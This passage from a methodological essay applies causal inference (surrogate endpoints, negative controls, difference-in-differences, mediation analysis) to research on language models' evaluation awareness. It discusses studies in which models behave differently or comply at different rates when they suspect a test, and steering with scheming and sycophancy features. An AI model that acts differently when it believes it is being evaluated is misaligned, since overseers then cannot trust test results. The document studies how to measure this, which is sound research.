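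They then steered GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, with each group of features. They gave the model programming questions along with text in the style of either an AI researcher or an ordinary user, and told it to add type hints if it suspected an evaluation. Its awareness score measured how accurately its type hints separated the two styles. Sycophancy features raised the score about as much as scheming features did. Steering with only the scheming features would have produced what looked like evidence of a special link between scheming and awareness.

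The score could also have risen because a model that follows instructions more eagerly will apply the type-hint rule more consistently, even if it is no better at recognising an evaluation. Baek and colleagues partly address this with a second experiment, in which they trained models to be more sycophantic and taught them the connection between type hints and evaluation through training documents instead of an instruction. Awareness scores rose clearly in three of the four models and less certainly in the fourth. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not rule out scheming. They also criticise a habit in alignment research of explaining a striking behaviour by a hard-to-measure construct, choosing two measurable proxies for it, and then treating a causal relation between the proxies as support for the explanation.

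### Tests of capability and tests of safety

Sometimes the target of an intervention combines two things with opposite effects. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* gives the example of total cholesterol, which includes both HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which contributes to it. The effect of lowering total cholesterol on heart disease therefore depends on which part falls.

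Evaluation awareness may be a mixture of this kind. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B treats a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions in some traces and as a test of its boundaries in others. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first kind of trace than in the second, depending on how the researchers had steered it.

The framing may not cause most of that gap. An obviously harmful request could prompt both talk of a safety test and a refusal, and keeping a sentence about a safety test in the trace, rather than cutting it, changed the refusal rate by only about four points. But framing seems to have some effect. When the researchers inserted talk of either kind of test into traces that had not mentioned testing, compliance moved in the predicted direction for 10 of the 11 insertions.

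An invented example shows why the mixture matters. Out of 100 rollouts, 20 mention a capability test, 20 mention a safety test and 60 mention neither, with refusal rates of 45, 80 and 60 per cent respectively. Assume that the framing causes these differences, and that removing it from a rollout makes that rollout behave like those that mention neither.

| Edit | Rollouts that mention a test | Refusals |
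|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 9 + 16 + 36 = 61 |
| Removes the capability framing | 20 | 12 + 16 + 36 = 64 |
| Removes the safety framing | 20 | 9 + 12 + 36 = 57 |

Both edits halve the mentions of testing, but one raises refusals and the other lowers them. "A 50 per cent reduction in awareness" could therefore describe either edit, so anyone who reports such a figure should count the two framings separately.

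There may be more than two components. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of awareness measurement across open-weight models. Only one of 15 correlations between the measurements was statistically significant. They also added various statements to harmful requests and measured the average compliance of 35 models. Compliance fell from 18.0 per cent to 13.2 per cent when they added that a grader would assess the response, but it also fell, to 12.2 per cent, when they added that the situation was real.

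If belief in a test changed compliance, these two statements should have pushed it in opposite directions. Perhaps both make the request seem more serious. The extra text alone is unlikely to be responsible, since an academic framing left compliance at 18.1 per cent.

### What each control excludes

The usual control for steering is to repeat the experiment with random directions of the same size. Nayan and colleagues did this with small models from Google's Gemma family. Steering along the awareness direction changed performance on three other tasks, while steering along random directions did not. This rules out that any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect.

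Passing the random-direction control does not show that the edit reduces refusal by changing awareness. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A random direction barely overlaps with the refusal direction, whereas an awareness direction might have a cosine of 0.3 with it. The edit would then pass the control easily even if it reduced refusal entirely through that overlap.

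A more demanding control uses directions for other traits, extracted in the same way, as in the comparison between sycophancy and scheming. Another uses random directions chosen to overlap with refusal as much as v does. If these random directions reduce refusal just as much, the overlap is enough to explain the result.

**Matched neutral rewordings.** The equivalent control for prompts is to change the wording but not the fact of interest. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1 per cent. Chance could explain the difference between the two rates, so the answers that changed after the gender swap don't by themselves show gender bias.

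Yang and colleagues describe every such edit as a compound treatment, because it changes the words along with the fact that the words express. They have a language model paraphrase each prompt, changing about the same share of tokens (words or parts of words) as the edit under study, and then test whether the edit has a larger effect than the paraphrase. When they applied this method to an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests reached significance. The method still detected a clear gender bias in a task where models guess people's occupations from short biographies.

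This control excludes general sensitivity to wording, but a simple count of changed answers can still miss a real effect. If swapping the gender always pushed diagnoses the same way while paraphrasing pushed them at random, both might change the same number of answers. Yang and colleagues therefore also use regression to estimate the direction of the change. The control does not solve the problem of information equivalence either. A neutral sentence of the same length as "this is a test" shows the effect of adding words, but it cannot separate the idea of a test from associated ideas, such as strictness.

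A **negative control outcome** is something that the intervention's side effects could change but the mechanism could not. One example is the background beliefs in the democracy experiment. Dafoe and colleagues recommend choosing beliefs that the wording is likely to shift and that influence the final answer, but that are about features democracy itself does not affect. They asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, to discourage respondents from treating its features as results of democracy.

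For an edit meant to change a model's awareness of being tested, one possible control outcome is how often the model refuses requests it already takes to be real. If the edit lowers refusal of those requests, it affects refusal by a route other than recognising a test. Arithmetic accuracy is a weaker control, because an unchanged control outcome rules out only the side effects that would have changed it. A change in accuracy would reveal general damage, but an edit that overlaps with the refusal direction could leave arithmetic unaffected.

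Controls that look similar can rule out different explanations. Nayan and colleagues ran 120 harmless requests through their procedure with identical wording in each condition, and the results differed by 0.14 percentage points on average. This shows that the procedure adds almost no noise, but because the wording was identical, this control could not reveal side effects of the added statements.

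**Difference-in-differences.** The last control subtracts the side effects instead of only looking for them. The researcher applies the edit to requests that contain a cue that this is a test, and to the same requests without the cue. The second group shows what the edit does when there is no recognition to remove. With invented refusal rates:

| | Before the edit | After the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
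| With the test cue | 70% | 45% | −25 points |
| Without the cue | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Difference | 10 points | 0 points | −10 points |

A team that tested only requests with the cue would attribute the full 25-point fall to reduced awareness. The comparison with requests that lack the cue suggests that 15 of those points are unrelated to the cue and that the other 10 might be related to it.

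The subtraction removes any side effect that is equally large with and without the cue, but equal size is a strong assumption. If, before the edit, the model refuses 98 per cent of requests with the cue and 60 per cent without it, the same push against refusal may lower the first rate much less than the second, and the subtraction will give the wrong answer. The comparison also fails if the model recognises some of the requests without the cue as tests, because the edit then removes recognition in both groups. A cue can also affect behaviour without the model recognising a test, and the flattering model organism may have learnt such a link. If the edit broke that link, the effect would also appear in the final difference.

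### Is every edit to a network fat-handed?

Someone might object that no edit to a neural network could satisfy Woodward's conditions. A single neuron can contribute to many computations, and every layer passes its results to the next, so a change in one place spreads. Philosophers have raised a similar objection to experiments on mechanisms in general. *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion in the extended cognition debate* reports Baumgartner and Gebharter's argument that experiments meant to show what belongs to a mechanism rely on fat-handed interventions, because a scientist cannot change what a whole mechanism does without changing some of its parts.

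The objection is partly right. Fixing a neuron at a chosen value is about as close as possible to an ideal intervention on that neuron, because nothing else in the network can then affect its value. But the claim is about awareness, and nobody knows exactly which neurons constitute it. Yang and colleagues make the same point about prompts, where it is clear which words an edit replaces but much less clear what else the replacement changes in the model's reading of the prompt.

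However, an edit can change many things without being fat-handed. If recognising a test consists of activity in a thousand neurons, changing recognition means changing those neurons. The fourth condition also allows changes further along the path, such as a model becoming less cautious because it no longer recognises the test. Only changes to causes of refusal outside that path count against the edit.

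Those changes do not have to be zero if the researcher can put an upper bound on their size. If refusals change by Δ in total and the side effects contribute at most b points in either direction, the mechanism contributes between Δ − b and Δ + b. If refusals fall by 20 points and the side effects contribute at most 5, awareness accounts for a fall of 15 to 25 points. If the side effects could be as large as 20 points, the data do not show that awareness contributed anything.

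In practice, the limit on the side effect has to come from controls, which are often less precise than they look. With 1,000 rollouts in each arm and a refusal rate near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error for a difference is about 4.4 points, so a control outcome that appears unchanged could still have shifted by that much. The researcher also has to argue that the side effect is no larger on the behaviour of interest than on the control outcome. That may be false if, for example, the control requests are clear-cut and the requests of interest are borderline, where a small influence changes more answers.

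It helps to use several interventions whose side effects are likely to differ, such as a prompt change, a steering direction and further training. The story about the assassination attempt shifted far fewer background beliefs than the plain description but gave the same result, which made the conclusion about democracies more convincing. Two steering directions extracted from the same pairs of prompts would not provide this support, because any flaw in the prompts would affect both.

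## When a change in the proxy predicts a change in the behaviour

Heart attack survivors are at greater risk of sudden death if their hearts often produce extra, early beats. Some drugs suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them would prevent deaths. The investigators first tried three drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed to an active drug or a placebo.

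Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, proved dangerous. *Effect of encainide and flecainide on mortality in a randomized trial* (1989), the preliminary report, reports that 56 of the 730 patients taking one of them (7.7 per cent) died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 per cent). The risk of death was about 2.5 times as high on the drugs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm and non-fatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs should have prevented, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. The final count, which Journal Watch reported in *Final Report CAST Study* (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Every patient in the comparison had responded well on the proxy, so an initial failure to suppress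 the beats cannot explain the result.

Extra beats served here as a surrogate outcome, one measured to infer a treatment's effect on a more important outcome. Researchers use surrogates because they give results sooner and in smaller trials. The inference assumes that the change T causes in P predicts the change in Y. Doctors had observed a link between extra beats and sudden death before the trial, but that link was not enough to show that the assumption was true.

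### The Prentice criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. P is a surrogate for Y if a test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on P is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on Y. Whether P qualifies therefore depends on which treatments are compared. Blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol.

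To make the definition usable, Prentice set two conditions. He wrote them for rates of events over time, but in a simpler form they are

Pr(Y | P, T) = Pr(Y | P)

Pr(Y | P) ≠ Pr(Y)

where Pr(Y | P) is the probability of each value of Y among people with a given P. The first condition, often called the Prentice criterion, means that once a researcher knows a patient's P, learning which treatment the patient received does not improve the prediction of Y. The second means that P carries some information about Y.

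The Prentice criterion is hard to meet. Some of Prentice's colleagues wanted to judge breast-cancer screening by the number of "advanced" cancers instead of waiting to count deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women outside it had almost no risk of dying from breast cancer. It would also have to be narrow enough that, among women inside it, screened and unscreened women ran the same risk. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea, and cited a prevention trial in which differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol did not produce the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

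Even a proxy that meets the criterion supports fewer conclusions than many people assume. As Berger showed in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* (2004), it guarantees that a treatment with an effect on Y also has an effect on P. It does not guarantee that a treatment with an effect on P has an effect on Y, which is what anyone using a surrogate wants to conclude. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, constructed a set of artificial data in which the second inference fails:

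| Value of P | Untreated patients | Treated patients | Share with outcome Y, in either arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 150 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 150 | 250 | 80% |
| Patients with outcome Y | 280 of 500 | 280 of 500 | 56% |

The share of patients with the outcome depends on P and not on the treatment, so the criterion holds. The treatment affects P by leaving far fewer patients in the middle group, but it adds as many patients to the bottom group as to the top one, and the total with the outcome stays the same. Prentice foresaw such cancellation and excluded it with a further assumption, which he expected to be harmless in most cases but thought researchers should justify.

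Cancellation can occur when P is a graded score, such as the 0-to-3 scale that Heidari and colleagues used for stated awareness, but not when P has only two values, as when it records whether a rollout mentions a test.

### A perfect correlation that misleads

When the Prentice criterion fails, a surrogate can even get the direction of the effect wrong. Take six invented people with these values of (P, Y), where higher is better for both:

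Untreated: (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3)

Treated: (3, 0), (4, 1), (5, 2)

Within each arm, the proxy P and the behaviour Y are perfectly correlated, but the treatment raises the mean of P from 2 to 4 and lowers the mean of Y from 2 to 1. Y equals P among the untreated and P − 3 among the treated, so a person with a P of 3 has a Y of 3 without treatment and 0 with it. A researcher who had seen only the untreated people would have concluded that Y equals P and predicted a mean Y of 4 under treatment.

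Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. *Criteria for surrogate end points* shows that it can occur with surrogates that meet any of several formal standards, even when P raises Y. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) identifies three possible sources, at least one of which must be present whenever the paradox occurs.

One is a direct effect of the treatment on Y that opposes its effect through P. In the example, P might raise Y point for point, adding 2 to the mean of Y, while the treatment lowers it by 3 without acting through P.

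Another is confounding, in which something else affects both P and Y. Suppose that each arm contains three people whose general health U is 1, 2 and 3, and that

Y = 1.5U − 0.5P

Untreated people have P = U, and treated people have P = U + 2. These equations produce the six pairs above, but now the treatment affects Y only through P. P lowers Y, and the positive correlation comes entirely from health, which raises both P and Y.

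Finally, the treatment may raise P in some people while P affects Y in others. Suppose it raises P by 4 in half of the population, where P has no effect on Y, and lowers P by 1 in the other half, where a one-point change in P changes Y by one point in the same direction. The mean of P then rises by 1.5 and the mean of Y falls by 0.5.

If P raises Y and the treatment does separate damage, a safer treatment that raises P is worth looking for, but if P lowers Y, that treatment would be harmful too. The six pairs fit both explanations equally well. CAST leaves a similar question open, because the drugs may have harmed patients by some other route, or frequent extra beats may have mainly been a sign of an already damaged heart.

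### Ways to validate a surrogate

Failing to find a violation of the Prentice criterion does not confirm it, because the trial may simply have been too small. Freedman and colleagues therefore proposed in 1992 to estimate how much of the treatment's effect on Y disappears after adjustment for P. If β is the effect of T on Y and β_P is the effect among people with the same P, the **proportion explained** is

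PE = 1 − β_P / β

and a value of 1 would mean that P accounts for the whole effect.

Buyse and Molenberghs calculated the proportion explained for a trial of the drug interferon-α in 190 patients with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys vision. Patients who had lost at least two lines on an eye chart after six months had about 19 times the odds of having lost at least three lines after a year. The drug roughly doubled the odds of both. The proportion explained was only 0.45, with a confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35, even though these results make loss at six months look like an excellent surrogate. Ten times as many patients with the same pattern of results would have narrowed the interval to between 0.22 and 0.75. Estimating the proportion precisely requires a precise estimate of the treatment's effect on Y, which would make the surrogate unnecessary.

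The PE is not a true proportion, because it can be negative. In the six-person example, β is −1 and β_P is −3, so the PE is −2. Comparing people who happen to have the same P is also different from setting P by experiment, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out, because P and Y may share other causes. Mediation analysis uses more carefully defined quantities, such as natural direct effects, but it needs assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

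**Principal stratification**, a method from Frangakis and Rubin, groups patients by the two values that P would take, one under each treatment, and compares Y between treatments within each group. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, each patient in a trial has a potential outcome for each treatment, but researchers see only one of them. One requirement for a valid surrogate is causal necessity, which means that the treatment can affect Y only if it affects P. The treatment should therefore not change Y in patients whose P would be the same under both treatments.

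Causal necessity would rule out extra beats as a surrogate for a drug that kills patients without changing their extra beats. But if the treatment in the six-person example raises everyone's P by 2, nobody has an unchanged P, so the requirement doesn't rule out P and the reversal still happens.

The groups are also hard to form, because nobody can observe a patient under both treatments. With a language model, however, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an edit, then check whether refusals change on prompts where the trace mentions a test both times or neither time. This works cleanly only if the model always picks its most likely next word. Otherwise outputs vary from run to run, and the researcher can compare only averages for each prompt.

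**Trial-level association** asks most directly whether changes in P predict changes in Y. Each randomised trial supplies one pair of numbers, the treatment's effect on P and its effect on Y, and researchers fit a line to the pairs from many trials:

ΔY = a + bΔP + error

The statistic R² is the share of the variation in ΔY between trials that the line accounts for. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, contrast this with individual-level association, which concerns whether patients with a better P also have a better Y. They report these results for cancer treatments:

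| Setting | Surrogate | Final outcome | Trials | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, drugs before surgery | Complete response (no tumour left at surgery) | Survival without events such as recurrence | 12 | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) |
| HER2-positive breast cancer, drugs after surgery | Disease-free survival | Overall survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, earlier analysis | Survival without progression | Overall survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) |
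| Advanced colorectal cancer, later analysis | Survival without progression | Overall survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) |

In the first setting, patients with a complete response had later events at less than half the rate of patients without one. But how much a drug raised the complete response rate barely predicted how much it improved event-free survival. Direct effects and confounding could both produce this mismatch. Doctors' decisions could too, because they may give more aggressive treatment after surgery to patients without a complete response. If that treatment prolongs life, a drug that produces fewer complete responses can lead to the same survival as one that produces more, even if a complete response does improve survival.

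The colorectal results show that a good surrogate can become less reliable. Buyse and colleagues link the lower R² to the growing number of treatments available after the disease progresses. They also warn that results from past trials may not apply to a drug with a new mechanism of action.

When this kind of validation works, it can shorten trials by years. In the HER2-positive group, about 20 per cent of patients have a recurrence or die within 6 years, but it takes about 13 years for 20 per cent to die. A high R² still does not show that the surrogate lies on the causal path to survival, and it does not rule out the paradox, which *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes as a remaining risk under either main approach to validation. Doctors can also apply bad results too widely, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they wrongly applied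 CAST's warning to heart conditions the trial never studied.

### What a benchmark would need

A developer who wants to use a benchmark score P as a surrogate for a model's behaviour in real use, Y, needs the same kind of record, covering many past changes to models and the effect of each on both P and Y. The new change also has to resemble those past changes.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat research on training methods as a problem of causal inference, and their definition of a treatment effect fits this purpose. For a training recipe ψ, which covers the data, the architecture and every other setting, the effect of a change a on an outcome y is

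τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

τ is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome with the unmodified recipe. Each past change would give one τ for the benchmark and one for behaviour in use.

A table of published models with both scores is no substitute, because it shows only an individual-level association, which model size or another factor may confound. König and colleagues give calendar time as an example. Newer models reach a given benchmark score with much less computation, perhaps because of better architectures, but developers have also increasingly tuned training data to resemble benchmark tasks.

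Training large models repeatedly is expensive, so researchers often experiment on cheaper substitutes, such as smaller models. This threatens what König and colleagues call external validity, because an effect found in a smaller model may not carry over to the large one. One team accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. However, several groups have found that such predictions hold only while the composition of the training data stays the same.

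Replacing the intervention or the outcome with a proxy threatens construct validity, because the experiment may measure the effect of something else. For example, privacy researchers often fine-tune a finished model on private text instead of including it in the original training. Fine-tuning usually goes over the text several times, so it exaggerates how much a model would leak after seeing the text once. Estimating a benchmark score from a small subset of its questions also saves compute, but it fails for the best models, which developers often most want to compare.

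Whether a new change resembles past ones is harder to check than how many past ones there were. Suppose that across 20 changes to a model's training data, each point gained on a safety benchmark went with half a point fewer harmful answers in use. That record is a reasonable guide to another change of the same kind, but a poor guide to an edit of the model's activations, to training on the benchmark's own questions, or to safety training that also alters how readily the model recognises a test. Each of these could change the score through a mechanism that was not involved in the earlier changes.

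The record can also go out of date if developers start using the score differently. If a team starts patching every poorly scoring model before release, the score will become a weaker predictor of behaviour in use, much as further treatment made complete response a weaker predictor of survival.

### Useful proxies or explicit causal claims

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, disagree about how far they can rely on proxies. Nanda and colleagues (2025) argued for a pragmatic approach in which researchers choose proxy tasks where success would advance an ultimate goal, and judge their methods by a model's behaviour on those tasks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) summarises and criticises this approach.

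There is a good case for judging a method by whether it produces useful results. The usual alternative is to judge it by internal measures, which can be misleading. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations accurately without finding a unique or meaningful set of features, and automatic descriptions of such features can score well even when the underlying structure is random. Some methods have produced useful results without a settled account of why they work. Steering directions can make a model refuse requests, and concepts that researchers extracted from a chess-playing system have helped grandmasters improve. In cancer trials, disease-free survival likewise helps researchers choose treatments whether or not it lies on the causal path to overall survival.

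Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations under which the model would pass the proxy task but fail the real goal. They want each claim to specify the quantity it concerns, the interventions it covers and the set of explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. One such set is the combinations of causal arrows through which an intervention could lower both refusals and mentions of testing.

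Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a model's inputs, we cannot tell from the data which of the two a feature represents, and more data of the same kind would not help.

Probes built on sparse-autoencoder features worked until the data changed, and edits to what a model "knows" worked until researchers paraphrased the question. A researcher who has stated the causal assumptions behind such a method can check them beforehand, while a purely pragmatic researcher discovers the limit when the method fails.

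Joshi and colleagues distinguish three levels of claim, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence for a claim at one level does not establish a claim at the next. "These activations predict refusal" is an association. "Changing these activations changes the refusal rate" describes the effect of an intervention. "On this jailbroken prompt, different activations would have made the model refuse" is a counterfactual.

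In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half of the claims could imply a higher level than the evidence supported. Those claims were not necessarily wrong, because the classification relied on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use by convention without intending a strong causal claim.

The criticism goes too far in one respect, because a proxy can predict behaviour without identifying anything inside the model if both the proxy and the behaviour were measured in similar past interventions. Explicit causal claims are also hard to support, and Joshi and colleagues concede that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally difficult to obtain. The pragmatic approach is enough for choosing between interventions like those already measured.

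Repeatedly selecting whatever improves the proxy makes that condition harder to keep. Write the change in a score as

ΔP = m + d

where m is the part that also appears in the behaviour and d is a direct effect on the score. Suppose that m and d vary independently among the candidate edits, each following a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, half of any gain in the score is then real, so an edit that raises it by 6 points improves the behaviour by 3. Now the team moves on to another kind of edit, for which d has a standard deviation of 4 points. The real share drops to 2² / (2² + 4²), or one fifth, and the same 6-point gain is worth only 1.2. Because scores now vary more, the team will also see larger gains than before, and may mistake them for faster progress.

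The team can detect this by measuring Y directly for some of its edits, including the ones it selected, and refitting the line. This is feasible for refusals of ordinary requests, which are easy to count. If a harmful action is too rare to observe in more than a few deployments, nobody can compile the record, and any prediction from the proxy has to rest on a causal argument about how the intervention works.

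## Splitting an effect between paths with mediation analysis

Mediation analysis divides a total effect between the paths that produce it. For example, a contraceptive pill may directly raise a woman's risk of blood clots, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy, which itself makes clots more likely. Pearl uses this example in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001) to explain why a total effect is sometimes not enough. The total depends on how many women would otherwise have become pregnant, so it varies between populations, whereas the direct effect reflects a stable biological relationship.

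How an effect is split between paths depends on which mediator the researcher names. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, give the example of a live flu vaccine. A virologist might name antibodies as the mediator, while a social scientist might name the form on which parents acknowledge the risks, because parents who have read it may skip their child's second dose.

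In the example below, the mediator is the edited language model's verbalisation (P), which researchers can observe in every rollout. The "direct" effect of the edit is then everything that does not pass through a sentence about testing, including any effect of awareness that the model does not verbalise.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let Y(t, p) be the outcome of a rollout (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise) if the experimenter sets the edit to t and the mention of a test to p, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. Let P(t) be the value p would take if the experimenter set only the edit, and let E be the average over rollouts.

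- **Total effect:** E[Y(1, P(1))] − E[Y(0, P(0))]. The experimenter applies the edit and lets mentions change with it.
- **Controlled direct effect at p:** E[Y(1, p)] − E[Y(0, p)]. The experimenter applies the edit but fixes every rollout at the same p.
- **Natural direct effect:** E[Y(1, P(0))] − E[Y(0, P(0))]. The experimenter applies the edit, but each rollout keeps the mention it would have had without the edit.
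- **Natural indirect effect:** E[Y(0, P(1))] − E[Y(0, P(0))]. The model stays unedited, but each rollout gets the mention it would have had with the edit.

In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992), Robins and Greenland set out the problem of separating the direct and indirect paths, and Pearl defined natural direct and indirect effects in their general form.

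Controlled and natural direct effects can differ even for one person. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when a drug gives him a headache, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on him is zero, because he would take no aspirin if he weren't on the drug, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. Its controlled direct effect is positive when aspirin is fixed at a normal dose.

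Now suppose that 40 per cent of untreated rollouts and 10 per cent of treated rollouts mention a test, with these refusal rates:

| | No mention of a test | Mention of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Treated | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Assume for the moment that the differences between these four cells are causal. Weighting them by how often each model mentions a test gives four averages:

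- Unedited model, its own mentions: 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.58
- Edited model, its own mentions: 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.42
- Edited model, the unedited model's mentions: 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.48
- Unedited model, the edited model's mentions: 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.52

The total effect is 0.42 − 0.58 = −0.16. The natural direct effect is 0.48 − 0.58 = −0.10, and the natural indirect effect is 0.52 − 0.58 = −0.06. These add up to the total effect, and just over a third of the fall in refusals passes through the mentions.

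### When the split depends on the order

The sum works out because a mention adds 20 points to refusal in both models. Change one number, so that the edited model refuses 0.40 of the time with a mention as well as without one. The edited model's refusal rate is then 0.40 whatever it mentions, and the total effect becomes −0.18. The four averages are now:

| | Mentions as in the unedited model | Mentions as in the edited model |
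|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Edited model | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Refusal can fall from 0.58 in the top left to 0.40 in the bottom right in two ways. If the experimenter applies the edit first, refusal falls by 0.18, and changing the mentions afterwards has no further effect. If the mentions change first, refusal falls by 0.06, and the edit then lowers it by another 0.12. The same data therefore support attributing either none or a third of the effect to the path through mentions.

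Both splits are correct. The −0.18 is the effect the edit would have if engineers redesigned it to leave mentions alone, and the −0.06 is the effect the loss of mentions would have on the original model. These are Pearl's two natural effects, which both start from the unedited model. They add up to −0.24, which is larger in size than the total effect because the edit and the mentions interact: a mention raises refusal only in the unedited model. A researcher who finds such an interaction should report both orders.

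Robins and Greenland showed that when the treatment and the mediator interact, even an experiment that randomises both cannot separate direct from indirect effects without further assumptions. Such an experiment can still measure how much of the effect would disappear if the mediator were blocked. In the example, with no mentions in either arm, refusal falls by 10 points, from 0.50 to 0.40, so blocking mentions removes 8 of the effect's 18 points. This figure uses only controlled effects and does not depend on the order.

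### What has to be true for the split to be causal

Imai and colleagues prove that ordinary averages like those above give the natural effects under an assumption called **sequential ignorability**. X denotes characteristics fixed before the intervention, such as the prompt, and ⊥ means "is independent of". The assumption has three premises.

1. **The intervention is as good as random:** {Y(t′, p), P(t)} ⊥ T, given X. Among rollouts of the same prompt, those that receive the edit do not differ beforehand from those that do not.
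2. **The mediator is as good as random within each arm:** Y(t′, p) ⊥ P(t), given T = t and X. Among edited rollouts of the same prompt, those that mention a test would not have refused more or less often for some other reason, and likewise among unedited ones.
3. **Every combination can occur.** For each kind of prompt, both arms contain some rollouts that mention a test and some that do not.

Assigning the edit at random justifies the premise about the intervention but not the one about the mediator. Robins and Greenland found that randomising the exposure alone is not enough to split the effect between paths, even in a crossover trial, where each person receives both treatments in turn.

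Comparing a language model's rollouts of the same prompt removes differences between prompts, but the model's random word choices still vary. One rollout might call the request "dangerous" early in its reasoning, then remark that this looks like a test, and then refuse. The word "dangerous" would be a common cause of the remark and the refusal. If the edit also makes the model use that word less, the intervention affects this common cause, and Imai and colleagues' result does not allow researchers to adjust for it. Robins proposed a version that does, but it assumes that the treatment and the mediator do not interact.

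**Post-treatment bias** is the error that can follow from comparing cases with the same value of something the treatment changed. Suppose that half of the requests are blatantly harmful and half are borderline. The model refuses 90 per cent of the blatant requests and 30 per cent of the borderline ones, and neither the edit nor a mention of testing makes any difference to that. The edit only makes mentions rarer. For 100 rollouts in each arm:

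| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that mention a test | 30 blatant, 10 borderline | 10 blatant |
| Refusals among them | 27 + 3 = 30 of 40 (75%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Rollouts that do not | 20 blatant, 40 borderline | 40 blatant, 50 borderline |
| Refusals among them | 18 + 12 = 30 of 60 (50%) | 36 + 15 = 51 of 90 (57%) |
| All refusals | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The edit has no effect on refusal by any path, yet refusal is higher with the edit both among rollouts that mention a test and among those that do not. The formulas from the worked example give a natural direct effect of +10 points and a natural indirect effect of −7.5 points for this table, although both are really zero. These errors arise because the edit changes which requests end up in each group. The edited model mentions a test only in response to blatant requests, and the blatant requests that no longer prompt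 a mention move to the group without one.

A researcher who had recorded how harmful each request was could avoid the error by comparing blatant requests only with other blatant requests, and borderline requests only with other borderline ones. But the edited model never makes a mention when the request is borderline, so the third premise fails and the data cannot show what the model would do if it did.

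Measurement error in the mediator usually makes the estimated indirect effect too small and the direct effect too large. In the first worked example, the intervention truly lowers refusal by 10 points directly and by 6 points through mentions of a test. If the software counting mentions catches only half of them in each arm and has no false positives, the measured rate of mentions falls by 15 points instead of 30. Some rollouts that did mention a test are also counted as not mentioning one, which narrows the gap in refusal between rollouts with and without a detected mention. The estimated indirect effect shrinks to between 2 and 3 points, and the direct effect grows to between 13 and 14.

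The same thing happens when researchers use mentions as a stand-in for awareness. Any effect of unspoken awareness on refusal will appear as a direct effect of the edit, so a large direct effect is only weak evidence against a role for awareness. The bias can also go the other way if error rates differ between the arms. An edit that only suppresses the wording makes awareness appear to fall when it hasn't, which can produce a spurious indirect effect.

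### An objection and a partial reply

Most published mediation analyses use two regressions, following a method that the psychologists Baron and Kenny popularised in 1986:

P = α₂ + β₂T + ε₂

Y = α₃ + β₃T + γP + ε₃

The direct effect is β₃, and the indirect effect is β₂γ. In the first worked example, β₂ is −0.30 and γ is 0.20, so the indirect effect is −0.06, as before. The model omits any interaction between T and P, so it cannot reproduce the two orders in the other example.

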